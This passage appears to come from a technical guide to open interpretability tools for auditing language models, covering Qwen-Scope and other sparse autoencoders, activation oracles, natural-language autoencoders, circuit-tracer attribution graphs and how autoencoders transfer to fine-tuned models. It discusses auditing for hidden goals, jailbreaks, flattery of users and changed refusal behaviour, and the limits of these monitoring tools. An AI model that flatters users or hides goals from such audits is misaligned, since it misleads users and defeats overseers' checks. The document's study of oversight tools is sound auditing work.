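Goodfire trained only one autoencoder for each of two models, the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B (at layer 19) and Llama 3.3 70B (at layer 50 of 80). Both layers are about three-fifths of the way through their models. An auditor can't use these autoencoders to see where in the model a concept first appears or which part of a layer produced it, but can still use them to read labels, as in the tests by Sheshadri and colleagues.

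### Qwen-Scope and what its makers did with it

Alibaba's Qwen team released the Qwen-Scope weights on 30 April 2026, according to the news site AI Beat, and the paper followed in May. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang et al., 2026) describes 544 autoencoders, in 14 groups, for seven models. Two of the models, 30B-A3B and 35B-A3B, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only about 3 billion of their weights for any one token. All the autoencoders are TopK, with 50 or 100 latents active at a time. The team trained them on samples of its own pretraining data and left out extremely large activations. These occurred mostly on the first token of a text, so an auditor should ignore latents on that token.

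SAELens can load these autoencoders too. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* page lists them for the 27B model, one per layer, each with 81,920 latents. Without writing code, readers can view latents from layer 11 of the pretrained Qwen3.5-2B on Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* page. The site has not enabled the function that runs a visitor's own text through the model.

Qwen's licence terms are less clear than Google's. On a model card, Qwen lists the licence as "other", named "qwen". Deng and colleagues also prohibit using interpretability tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for anything but scientific research, and Qwen (2026) warns on a model card that violators automatically lose their authorisation. Reading latents during an audit hardly interferes with a model's capabilities. A company that suppresses a latent in a commercial product might breach the terms if they are read literally,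 although Deng and colleagues present this kind of intervention as a use of the suite. The project owner reserves the right to decide what the terms mean, so such a company should ask first.

Deng and colleagues demonstrate steering with the simplest possible change to the model. They take the activation h in the residual stream and replace it with

h′ = h + αd

where d is the direction of one latent and α sets the strength. A positive α amplifies the concept and a negative one suppresses it. In one example, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt and slipped into Chinese partway through. The team ranked the latents by activation on the faulty answer, found latent 6159, which responds to Chinese, and suppressed it. The answer stayed in English. In another example, they amplified a latent for classical Chinese, and the model continued a modern story in the classical style. These are two chosen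 cases with no success rate attached. A later test in the same paper is stronger evidence: removing the Chinese direction just before a switch made switches to Chinese rarer, while removing the direction for an unrelated language had almost no effect.

The suite can also compare benchmarks, the question sets that developers use to rank models. Deng and colleagues run a model on each question and note which latents are active on the last token. They then ask how quickly the collection of latents stops growing as they add questions in random order. If c_n is the average share of the benchmark's latents that n questions activate, and F is the total number of different latents that all N questions activate, their redundancy score is

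R̂ = (c_1 + c_2 + … + c_N) / F

A high score means that many questions activate the same few latents. Deng and colleagues compared the score with a direct measure of redundancy, which is how well small random subsets of a benchmark reproduce its full ranking of 26 model checkpoints. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85. Both tend to rise with the number of questions, so some of this agreement may come from benchmark size alone. Deng and colleagues point to exceptions, such as SuperGPQA, which has 26,529 questions and fairly low redundancy, but they don't report the correlation with size held constant.

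They also measured overlap between benchmarks. Of the latents that GSM8K (elementary word problems) activates, 63% also appear for MATH (competition problems), while only 10% of MATH's latents appear for GSM8K. They conclude that a test suite containing MATH can safely drop GSM8K, which seems premature because more than a third of GSM8K's latents do not appear for MATH.

To classify toxic text, the team used 5,000 examples in each of 13 languages. They looked for latents active much more often on toxic texts than on clean ones, chose up to ten at a layer, and flagged any text that activated at least one. This required no further training. In English, the F1 score, which combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are toxic, exceeded 0.90 for both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. A tenth of the examples was enough to find latents that worked about 99% as well. Latents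 found in English also worked for Russian and French, but much less well for Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

Half of the texts in this test were toxic, which is rarely true of real traffic. If the rule catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, its F1 on a balanced test is 0.90. In 10,000 messages of which 100 are toxic, it would catch 90 and wrongly flag 990, so only one flagged message in twelve would be toxic. The rule could still help an auditor decide what to read first. Deng and colleagues do not compare it with an ordinary trained classifier, so its accuracy is not a reason to prefer it to one.

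The training penalty targets the same fault as the first steering example. During fine-tuning, the team adds a second term to the usual prediction loss:

L = L_prediction + λ · Σ max(0, f_s(x) − α_j)

Here f_s(x) is the score of a latent for the unwanted language before the activation function, and α_j is that latent's usual score on text in language j. This adds a penalty to the fine-tuning loss whenever the latent rises above its usual score on text in another language. On a dataset of 210,000 examples, the penalty cut the share of Qwen3-1.7B's answers that switched into Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22%, and the share that switched into Korean from 0.36% to zero. Qwen3-8B improved less on Chinese, from 0.96% to 0.66%. Performance on other tasks was only roughly preserved. In a run with 110,000 examples, the 8B model lost about two points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and gained about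 two on a coding test.

Deng and colleagues could not use the penalty against endless repetition, because the latents that rise when a model gets stuck in a loop are also active when a user asks it to repeat a question. Suppressing them would damage ordinary behaviour. The researchers instead amplified those latents to produce looping answers, and used these as bad examples in reinforcement learning. An auditor who found these latents by studying broken outputs might label them "stuck in a loop" and then flag every harmless quotation as a fault.

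A similar caution applies to an experiment with safety data. The team looked for safety-related latents that their existing fine-tuning examples rarely or never activated, and generated new examples to activate them. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 4,000 ordinary safety examples and 4,000 of the new ones. This model handled 77.75% of harmful and harmless test requests correctly, against 71.75% for a model trained on 8,000 ordinary examples. The gain came entirely from fewer wrongful refusals, which fell from 34.5% to 20.5% of harmless requests. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 22% to 24%.

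The suite's developers produced all of these results, and none involves searching a model for behaviour that someone has hidden. Deng and colleagues list that kind of auditing as future work, along with comparing a model before and after fine-tuning.

### Instruments that answer in words

Two newer instruments describe an activation in ordinary language, so nobody has to label latents.

An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the model they want to examine and fine-tune the copy with LoRA. To use the oracle, an auditor runs the original model, or a fine-tuned variant of it, on some prompt and saves the activations from one layer. The auditor then writes a new prompt for the oracle. It gives the layer number, a placeholder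 (a question mark) for each saved activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" While the oracle processes this prompt, the software adds each saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder, just after the second layer:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The fraction turns v into a vector of length one, and multiplying by ‖h‖ gives it the same length as the oracle's own activation. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. A saved activation of (0, 20) then becomes (0, 5), and the sum is (3, 9). A saved activation of (0, 0.1) would give the same sum. The oracle receives the direction of a saved activation but not its length. An auditor can therefore feed in very small vectors, such as the difference between two versions of a model, but the oracle gets no information about how large the difference was.

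Training uses about a million examples of three kinds. In some, the oracle receives activations from a conversation in which the model had instructions to play a role, such as a pirate, and answers questions about those instructions. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, taken from seven existing datasets. In the rest, the oracle receives activations from 1 to 20 neighbouring tokens and predicts the words just before or after them. Any text can supply these last examples, so nobody needs to write the answers.

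Karvonen and colleagues released code and trained oracles for the chat versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B. Training the Qwen3-8B oracle took 10 hours on an H100, about $30 at the price assumed earlier, and training the 70B oracle took 90 hours on an H200, a newer Nvidia GPU. Many developers can use the same oracle, since Karvonen and colleagues applied theirs to fine-tuned variants of the models without training them on those variants.

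*Building Better Activation Oracles* (June 2026) describes a problem with testing activation oracles. Activations carry a good deal of information about the surrounding text, so an oracle might reconstruct the text and answer by reading it, as any language model could. Its answers would be correct, but an auditor who already has the transcript would learn nothing new. The paper also criticises the conversation dataset and the word-prediction task in the standard training recipe. Partial remedies include better conversations, activations from several layers at once and a stronger injection, but the paper concludes that the biggest gains probably depend on finding a better training task. Until one is found, an auditor should give more weight to an oracle's answer when the transcript could not have supplied it.

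A natural-language autoencoder describes a model's activations in text without being asked questions about them. *Natural language autoencoders produce unsupervised explanations of LLM activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two language models. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a description of it, and the reconstructor produces an activation from that description alone. Reinforcement learning trains both models to bring the reconstructed activation closer to the original. *TinyNLA* is a small rebuild of the method on a laptop GPU with 4 GB of memory.

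The arrangement resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a passage of text in place of the active latents. Unlike with an oracle, an auditor who has both halves can check a description by rebuilding the activation from it and measuring the error. A large error means the description missed something, but a small error does not prove that every statement in it is true. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, and the reconstructor may rely on some phrases and ignore others.

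Anthropic uses the method on its own models. *Natural Language Autoencoders* gives the example of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes replied to English queries in other languages. The method's descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible, whereas the Qwen team treated a similar fault with a single latent.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also released their training code, along with trained autoencoders for popular open models. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Natural Language Autoencoders* lists the models as Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B and 27B, and Llama 3.3 70B. Visitors can try some of the autoencoders on a Neuronpedia page, which Lin and Chanin announced in May as a collaboration with Anthropic (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026).

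Training a new one probably takes much more computation than training an activation oracle. If both halves are as large as an 8-billion-parameter target model and each description has 100 tokens, writing one description takes about 200 operations per weight, and adjusting the two halves takes about 600 each. Training on one activation therefore takes 1.1 × 10¹³ operations, roughly 7,000 times as many as an autoencoder with 32,768 latents needs. A million activations would take about six hours at half of an H100's peak speed, but models that write text one token at a time usually run far below that. Developers whose models are on Anthropic's list don't need to train one, and others may find an activation oracle more practical.

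### Models that the suites leave out

Even where a suite exists, it may not cover the version of the model that developers build on. Kroonen AI's page for *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* links to a list of 518 models on Hugging Face that derive from Qwen3.5-9B, a count that includes the autoencoder itself. These models derive from the chat version, but Qwen-Scope covers only the pretrained version at that size. Its autoencoders may not fit models that have been through Alibaba's chat training and then further training by other developers.

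Another group at Alibaba is working on part of this gap. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on the chat versions of Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, at all three sites in every layer, and on the residual stream of the first nine layers of Qwen3-8B. In June 2026 they promised to release the weights "in the coming months". They trained on educational web pages rather than conversations, so the autoencoders may be weaker on the behaviour that chat training adds. They also found that replacing attention outputs with the autoencoders' reconstructions disturbed Qwen3-1.7B's predictions more than replacing the residual stream did. Lieberum and colleagues found that the residual stream was the most sensitive site in Gemma 2, so advice about which site to read in one model family may not hold in another.

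Some model sizes have no suite. Qwen-Scope doesn't include Qwen3.5-4B, a convenient size for a developer with one GPU. An individual has released an autoencoder for one layer of that model, *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*. It was trained on 200 million tokens of residual-stream activations and comes with a catalogue of labelled latents for reasoning. Goodfire's autoencoder for Llama 3.3 70B also covers only one of the model's 80 layers. The suites in the table are all for Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3, Qwen3 or Qwen3.5, so none of them fits OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma 4.

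The delay between a model and its suite has varied widely. Gemma Scope appeared about a month after Gemma 2 9B, and Llama Scope three months after Llama 3.1. Google released Gemma 3 in March 2025 but did not announce Gemma Scope 2 until December. Alibaba published autoencoders for Qwen3 a year after the model's release. The delay for Qwen3.5 was much shorter, with the first individual autoencoder appearing in March 2026 and Qwen-Scope at the end of April. A developer who fine-tunes a model in its first weeks will usually have to ship before a suite exists.

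By the time a suite is released, developers may be moving to the next generation of models. Alibaba has since released Qwen3.8-27B, and an individual has made a suite for it trained on code, *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*. Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-27B both have 64 layers and activations of 5,120 numbers, so an autoencoder for Qwen3.5-27B will accept activations from the newer model without an error message. It will return 50 or 100 latents for every token, with any labels they have. If Alibaba trained the newer model from scratch, those labels would be meaningless. Measuring the fraction of variance unexplained on a few thousand tokens would reveal the problem, but a newcomer may not know to do this.

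### Why laboratories release the tools

Google says it aims to support outside research. McDougall and colleagues were encouraged by others' work with the first Gemma Scope, and they end their paper with a list of problems for the safety and interpretability communities. These include explaining jailbreaks, detecting the traces that fine-tuning leaves, testing whether autoencoders can reveal that a model has hidden goals, and checking whether autoencoders beat simpler methods at practical tasks.

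Deng and colleagues on the Qwen team want developers to use latents for debugging, data selection and training, and Alibaba benefits if that makes Qwen models easier to build on. Anthropic released its natural-language autoencoders to support further research. It released them for other companies' models because outsiders cannot download Claude. Goodfire also promotes itself by releasing a free autoencoder.

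None of these motives guarantees another suite. Google DeepMind wrote in its announcement of Gemma Scope 2 that it had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs", though it still hoped the release would be useful. McDougall and colleagues likewise say they are less excited about inventing new kinds of autoencoder than about tracing circuits and debugging strange behaviour in real models. The team still finished a very large release, so it may keep releasing tools despite the change in priorities. But a developer that plans to audit each new version of a product for several years cannot assume that Google will cover every future Gemma model, and may have to budget for training its own autoencoder or activation oracle.

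## Tracing circuits with open tools

An autoencoder lists the concepts active at one place in a model, but it doesn't show their effects. An auditor who finds a latent for flattery and a latent for money on the same token can't tell whether either affected the answer. An attribution graph, which covers one prompt and one next token, shows which latents raised or lowered the model's score for that token and which earlier latents activated those. Since May 2025, anyone with a web browser has been able to draw these graphs for a few open models.

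### Building a graph

A graph needs transcoders for every layer. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* replaces each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction, so that labelled latents take the place of neurons. If the model runs with only this change, errors accumulate from layer to layer. With the paper's largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the real model's on only half of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that were easy for the model.

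They therefore make two corrections for the prompt under study. First, they measure the transcoder's error at each layer and token and add it back as a fixed quantity. Second, they record how strongly each token drew on each earlier token in the original run, and how much the model rescaled its activations, and reuse those numbers. On this one prompt, the patched model then reproduces the original's activations and output exactly.

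Freezing also simplifies the arithmetic. Apart from the threshold on each latent, everything between two latents is now multiplication and addition. The direct influence of an earlier latent s on a later latent t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) is a weight that adds up every route from s to t through the residual stream and the frozen attention. One backward pass through the model, starting at t, gives the influence of everything earlier on t. These influences add up exactly to t's score before the threshold.

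Suppose a latent for Dallas has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a latent for Texas, so it adds 2.0 to the Texas latent's score. A latent for "state" adds 0.6 and the transcoders' errors add 0.9, for a total of 3.5. If the Texas latent's threshold is 2.5, it activates, and the Dallas latent supplied 57% of its input.

A real graph is much bigger. Anthropic's transcoders have about a hundred active latents per token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. To prune the graph, the software converts the influences on each node into shares, multiplies the shares along each route to the output, and adds up the routes. If Dallas supplies 57% of the input to the Texas latent, and that latent supplies 40% of the input to the output "Austin", then Dallas contributes 0.57 × 0.40, or 23%, by that route. By default, the software keeps the nodes that together account for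 about 80% of the influence on the output, which usually removes nine in ten. For one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes, while a looser setting left 236.

A person then labels the remaining latents and groups those with the same role. In a prompt that the model completes with the acronym DAG, three latents respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. They belong together because only the word's first letter matters here. Anthropic's researchers tried to automate this step but found no method that covered all the groupings they needed.

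The finished graph is still a hypothesis, because a transcoder can predict an MLP's output correctly using a different computation from the model's. Developers can test the graph by changing a group of latents in the real model and checking whether later latents and the output respond as predicted.

### From a prompt about Dallas to a tested graph

In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) repeated one of Anthropic's experiments, using Gemma 2 2B. They gave the model a sentence asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model's most likely next word was "Austin", at 44%. It could have reached this answer by working out the state first, or through a learned direct link between Dallas and Austin.

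The graph contained latents for Texas between the two cities. In the version saved on Neuronpedia, the Texas group has six latents, from layer 4 to layer 20, and another group of four makes the names of capital cities more likely as outputs. Hanna and colleagues drew a second graph for the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas, and found latents for California in the corresponding position.

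For the test, they returned to the Dallas prompt and, in layers 16 to 21 only, multiplied the activations of the Texas latents by −4 and set the California latents to ten times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely word at 30%. If the model had relied only on a direct link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state latents should have had little effect.

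These changes are much larger than any that occur when the model runs normally. The second most likely word after the change was "San", probably the start of San Francisco or San Diego, so the California latents may promote Californian place names in general as well as the state's capital. Hanna and colleagues present the experiment as a demonstration of their software and don't report a success rate over many prompts. Anthropic's tests similarly favor the method, because for each group of latents in the acronym example, the researchers chose the range of layers where the change had the largest effect on the output.

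### What the graph leaves out

The transcoders' errors appear in the graph as error nodes, one for each layer and token. An error node influences later latents, but it has no label and nothing leads into it, so it can't be traced back any further. *Circuit Tracing* describes a severe case in which a prompt written in scrambled letters asks for a program that searches for passwords, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. Auditors often want to study this kind of prompt, but transcoders handle it badly because it is unlike their training text.

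Two scores measure how much of a graph does not depend on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt rather than at an error node. It is harder to keep high because errors add up over successive steps. If each step loses a tenth of its input to errors, only about 66% of the influence is left after four steps. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for the pretrained Qwen3-8B and released its weights. It was the best of the four designs they compared. Over 100 prompts, its graphs averaged 0.90 for completeness and 0.62 for replacement, which means more than a third of the influence on the output came from errors.

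Because attention is frozen, the graph also shows what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model moved it. After a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off at "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but leaves out that attention found the name by looking for what had followed "Aunt" before. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War explains even less. It shows that the model answered B because of a latent that is active after the letter B, but not how the model picked out 1945. Anthropic's researchers found many such cases, and call their graphs "essentially useless" there. Hanna and colleagues list tracing through attention patterns among the features they still want to add.

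Graphs also leave out inactive latents, even though a latent's absence can fully explain a behavior. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, "can't answer" latents are suppressed when the question is about a famous person. If they are suppressed by mistake, the model can invent an answer, and a default graph would not show the suppression. An auditor who wants to know why a fine-tuned model has stopped refusing certain requests faces the same problem. One remedy is to compare a prompt the model refuses with one it answers, and add to the graph any latent that is active in only one of them.

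### The circuit-tracer library

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library on 29 May. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote the library in Anthropic's Fellows programme, and Decode Research connected it to Neuronpedia. It finds the graph, displays it so that users can label and group its parts, and changes latents to test it. It doesn't train transcoders, so it only works on models that already have them.

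A developer loads a model and its transcoders with one command and produces a graph with another. The transcoders are often much larger than the model, so the library keeps their decoders on disk and loads only the parts it needs. Hanna and colleagues recommend a GPU with at least 15 GB of memory for Gemma 2 2B and up to 40 GB for larger models. They tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, whereas earlier open software stopped at 2 billion. Gemma 2 2B also runs on the free GPUs of Google Colab, a service for running code in a browser.

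Long prompts are a problem because the number of active latents grows with the number of tokens, and each latent needs its own backward pass. By default the library traces at most 7,500 latents. At a hundred active latents per token, as in Anthropic's transcoders, that covers a prompt of 75 tokens, and the instructions a company gives its chatbot are often longer. The developer can then raise the limit, which makes tracing slower, or accept a graph with some latents missing.

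The list of supported models has grown since the paper. The package page for *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) gives these:

| Model | Sizes | Transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 2B | Single-layer, and cross-layer with 426,000 or 2.5 million latents |
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B, pretrained and chat | Single-layer |
| Llama 3.2 | 1B | Single-layer and cross-layer |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B | Single-layer |
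| gpt-oss | 20B | Cross-layer |

Gemma 3 needs an alternative version of the library's core, which is experimental and slower and uses more memory. The installable package comes from another developer's copy of the code, so a team that wants the original should install it from Decode Research's repository. Qwen3.5 is not on the list, and Qwen-Scope can't supply the missing transcoders because it has only residual-stream autoencoders. Developers can add their own transcoders, but Anthropic estimates that training a cross-layer one for a 9-billion-parameter model takes about 3,800 H100-hours.

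Gemma 3 users also have to choose a dictionary size. Google DeepMind recommends its transcoders with skip connections, which add a direct linear path from the MLP's input to its output. It says larger dictionaries give richer graphs but can require a great deal of compute, and suggests 16,000 latents per layer instead of 262,000. At four bytes per weight, transcoders for all 62 layers of the 27B model take up about 44 GB at the smaller size and 700 GB at the larger.

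### Graphs without code

On Neuronpedia, a user types a prompt and gets a graph with labelled latents. They can group the latents, save the graph and share it as a link. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, says that generating a graph takes a few seconds for Gemma 2 2B. Two weeks after the launch, users had made almost 5,000 graphs. The site later added Qwen3-4B.

Neuronpedia runs its own copies of these models, so a developer can't use the site to trace a prompt through a privately fine-tuned model. They have to run the library themselves, and can then upload the graph to the site to explore it.

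The automatic labels can be wrong. Neuronpedia's older method labeled latent 5943 in layer 21, part of the capital-city group in the saved Dallas graph, as a mixture of locations, political words and code. A newer method, which also uses the words a latent makes more likely, labels the same latent "cities". The older method labeled another latent "citation numbers", but that latent actually made the model write the digit 8. Lin warns that the newer method may miss subtle patterns that run over longer texts.

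People also mislabel latents. Anthropic's researchers labelled the latents that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition, then checked the labels against every sum of two numbers below 100. They found numerous errors. For example, they had labelled one latent "a result ending in 5" when it meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9". Nobody can check labels such as "flattery" or "deception" this completely.

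### How often a graph gives an answer

Anthropic's researchers roughly estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The cases they published were successes. They had designed the method and trained the transcoders themselves, so an engineer drawing a first graph will probably do worse.

*Circuit Tracing* says that graphs take considerable time and effort to understand, even after pruning. As a rough guide, if someone spends three minutes on each node, the acronym graph with 55 nodes takes nearly three hours and the version with 236 nodes takes almost twelve. At three hours per graph and one success in four, each satisfying account takes about twelve hours, not counting any testing.

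### Doubts about transcoders

Anthropic's researchers also checked how well the graphs predict the effects of changing the model. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first one off. When they made the same change in the patched model and the real one, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (identical directions would score 1), but the differences grew considerably in later layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for long chains.

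Cross-layer transcoders make graphs easier to read, partly by merging steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain of latents, all for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder reduced them to latents in the first layer. But the single-layer version also contained latents for Copenhagen and Denmark that reinforced each other, which the merged graph can't show. Zhuo and colleagues cite Lange and colleagues' observation that a latent in an early layer can write to all later layers with little extra penalty, which helps explain such mergers. Training may therefore favour early latents even where the model does the computation in later layers.

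In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) raise a more basic doubt about how much transcoders add to the neurons a model already has. Piotrowski is one of circuit-tracer's two main authors. They searched 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for "neuron features", which are latents whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7.

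Such copies make up a minority of each dictionary but are active far more often than other latents. They account for 58% of all activations in the late layers of Gemma 3 1B and 83% in those of Gemma 3 27B. In attribution graphs, they make up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for every transcoder except one, which had about 38%. Early layers have far fewer of these copies.

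The rest of the dictionary did poorly in two tests. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their random starting values, and counted the latents that appeared in both. With 32,000 latents, about 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of those were copies of neurons. With a million latents, only 22,000 recurred, or about 2%. They also compared how the transcoder and the real MLP respond to tiny changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the whole transcoder and the neuron copies alone both scored about 0.3, and the other latents scored about 0.05.

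Anthropic's researchers earlier compared transcoders with neurons, keeping only the strong activations, and found transcoders better on every measure. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first. They then trained a single linear correction for the output of the strongest neurons. With this correction, the neurons disturbed the model's predictions less than transcoders did, but still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

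The same paper also gives good reasons to keep transcoders. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers picked the best-matching latent and the best-matching neuron, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The latent responded to the right phrase 76% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. In another example, Gemma 3 4B used three neurons with mixed meanings for the colour red, and the transcoder combined neurons into latents that stood for red alone. Auditors are often looking for narrow concepts like these. The study covers pretrained models and mostly English text, and it tests the response to tiny changes, not to the large ones people use to check graphs.

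An auditor can still use a latent that copies a neuron, since its label describes something the model computes. Latents that might vanish if the transcoder were retrained are more of a concern. Before relying on one, an auditor should test it by changing it in the real model, or look for an equivalent in a transcoder of another size.

Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with an expansion factor below four, which they say practically rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. If they mean four latents per neuron, as the remark about mixture-of-experts models suggests, Google DeepMind's cheap option is below that minimum. Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons per layer, so 16,000 latents is a factor of about 1.6. The advice also applies to the gpt-oss-20b transcoder on circuit-tracer's list, since gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model. Developers whose models lack good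 transcoders could build graphs directly from neurons, which need no training. *Circuit Tracing* also suggests this fallback.

### One prompt and a whole model

Each graph explains one token, and a 200-word reply has more than 200 tokens, so the auditor has to choose which one to explain. The method therefore suits questions that ordinary testing has already raised. If a chatbot praises a bad business plan, an auditor can draw the graph for the first word of praise and see whether the influence comes from the plan or from the user's remark that they have worked on it for years. The auditor can then suppress the latents for that remark and check whether the praise disappears.

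To test whether the same mechanism operates on other prompts, the auditor needs a larger experiment. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes one that an auditor could follow. Hanna and Ameisen gave five Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because "accountant" follows. Reading a subset of the graphs by hand, they found latents for the coming noun that were active before the article. They then wrote a rule that picked out such latents automatically in every example. Switching these latents off made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five made the models much better at it on examples they had got wrong. Multiplying randomly chosen latents did not help.

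This is much stronger evidence than a single graph, but it depended on a task with a known right answer and a rule for recognising the relevant latents, and many audit questions have neither.

Anthropic's researchers also tried to read the connections between latents directly from the transcoder's weights, which would cover all prompts at once. Apart from narrow areas such as addition, they found most of the connections hard to understand. Two latents can have a large weight between them that looks important but has no effect, because they are never active together. No one can yet draw a graph of a whole model that an auditor could search for unwanted behaviour.

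Graphs that show nothing suspicious are therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. At three hours each, twenty graphs take about a week and a half of full-time work. Perhaps five will satisfactorily explain the model's output, and none will reveal a behaviour that the twenty prompts don't trigger.

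## Whether a released autoencoder still fits a fine-tuned model

A released autoencoder is trained on one version of a model, but developers usually want to audit their own fine-tune, which has different activations. In most published tests, an autoencoder trained on a pretrained model worked nearly as well on the chat version, though some clearly failed. Even an autoencoder with good average scores may lack a feature for what the fine-tuning taught.

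### What fine-tuning does to activations

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so the same text produces different activations from the first changed layer onwards. For one token at one site,

x′ = x + δ

where x is the original model's activation, x′ is the fine-tuned model's, and δ is the shift. Training set the autoencoder's directions and thresholds to suit x, not x′.

Fine-tuning may do no harm if it shifts activations along directions already in the dictionary. For example, a model that flatters users more after fine-tuning may activate its existing praise latent more often. Changing the scale of activations can do more damage. In the earlier example with four latents and a threshold of 2.5, only praise was active for the activation (2.0, 2.3), and the FVU was about 0.5%. If fine-tuning makes that activation 30% longer, it becomes (2.6, 2.99). French text now scores 2.6, recipes 2.99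 and praise 3.95. All three pass the threshold, so the decoder adds all three directions and overshoots. L0 rises from 1 to 3, and the FVU rises to 99%. If fine-tuning instead shortens the activation by 20%, praise scores 2.43 and no latent is active. In both cases the activation's direction is unchanged, so the model may represent exactly what it did before. Using four heavily overlapping latents exaggerates the effect, but fixed thresholds can cause the same problem in a real dictionary.

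A shift in a direction the dictionary lacks is harder to notice. The decoder can't rebuild that part of the activation, so it ends up in the reconstruction error. Sometimes a latent with a similar direction picks up some of it, and the auditor reads a misleading label.

A poor fit usually raises the FVU, which goes above 1 if the autoencoder does worse than always predicting the average activation. It may also raise delta loss. L0 can move in either direction, except in TopK autoencoders such as Qwen-Scope's, where it is fixed. None of the three measures has a standard threshold for a good fit, so a developer has to compare the scores with those the same autoencoder gets on the model it was trained on.

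### Chat versions of pretrained models

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, trained a separate autoencoder on each of three pretrained models and their chat versions. They used activations from the residual stream at a middle layer and a public collection of general text, the Pile. They then tested each autoencoder on the other model in its pair. In the chat version of Mistral-7B, the pretrained model's autoencoder gave nearly the same prediction error as the chat model's own, although it used more latents per token. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results.

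Each autoencoder failed on some unusually large activations from the other model, which Kissane and colleagues left out of these measurements. These activations came from about 0.2% of the tokens in each version of Mistral-7B. More than half were from the marker that starts each text, and nearly all the others were from line breaks and paragraph signs. When included, they caused errors that spread through the rest of the calculation. An auditor can skip these tokens, but chat transcripts contain many line breaks, and some come just before a reply, where an auditor may especially want to look.

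The swap failed completely for the first-generation Gemma 2B. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to the model's chat training, which had changed the weights by an unusually large amount.

Most of these measurements used general text rather than chats. The researchers also ran a small test in which they gave Mistral's chat version about 50 instructions and recorded its replies. Both autoencoders rebuilt the activations from these chats less accurately than those from the Pile, but the pretrained model's autoencoder again did about as well as the chat model's.

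The Llama Scope team ran a larger test, applying 64 residual-stream autoencoders trained on the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B to the chat version as it processed 4,000 real chat histories. L0 and delta loss got noticeably worse only at the last layer. With the larger dictionary at layer 15, delta loss was 0.162 in the pretrained model and 0.090 in the chat model. The team warns that the lower figure doesn't mean a better fit, because predicting chat text may be less sensitive to errors.

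Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, measured delta loss on the same general text for the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the successor to the model that failed. Over 409,000 tokens, a Gemma Scope autoencoder raised the loss by 0.863 in the pretrained model and 0.886 in the chat model. The difference is under 3%, so the autoencoder fits the two about equally. It fits neither very closely, since a rise of 0.863 more than doubles the model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between.

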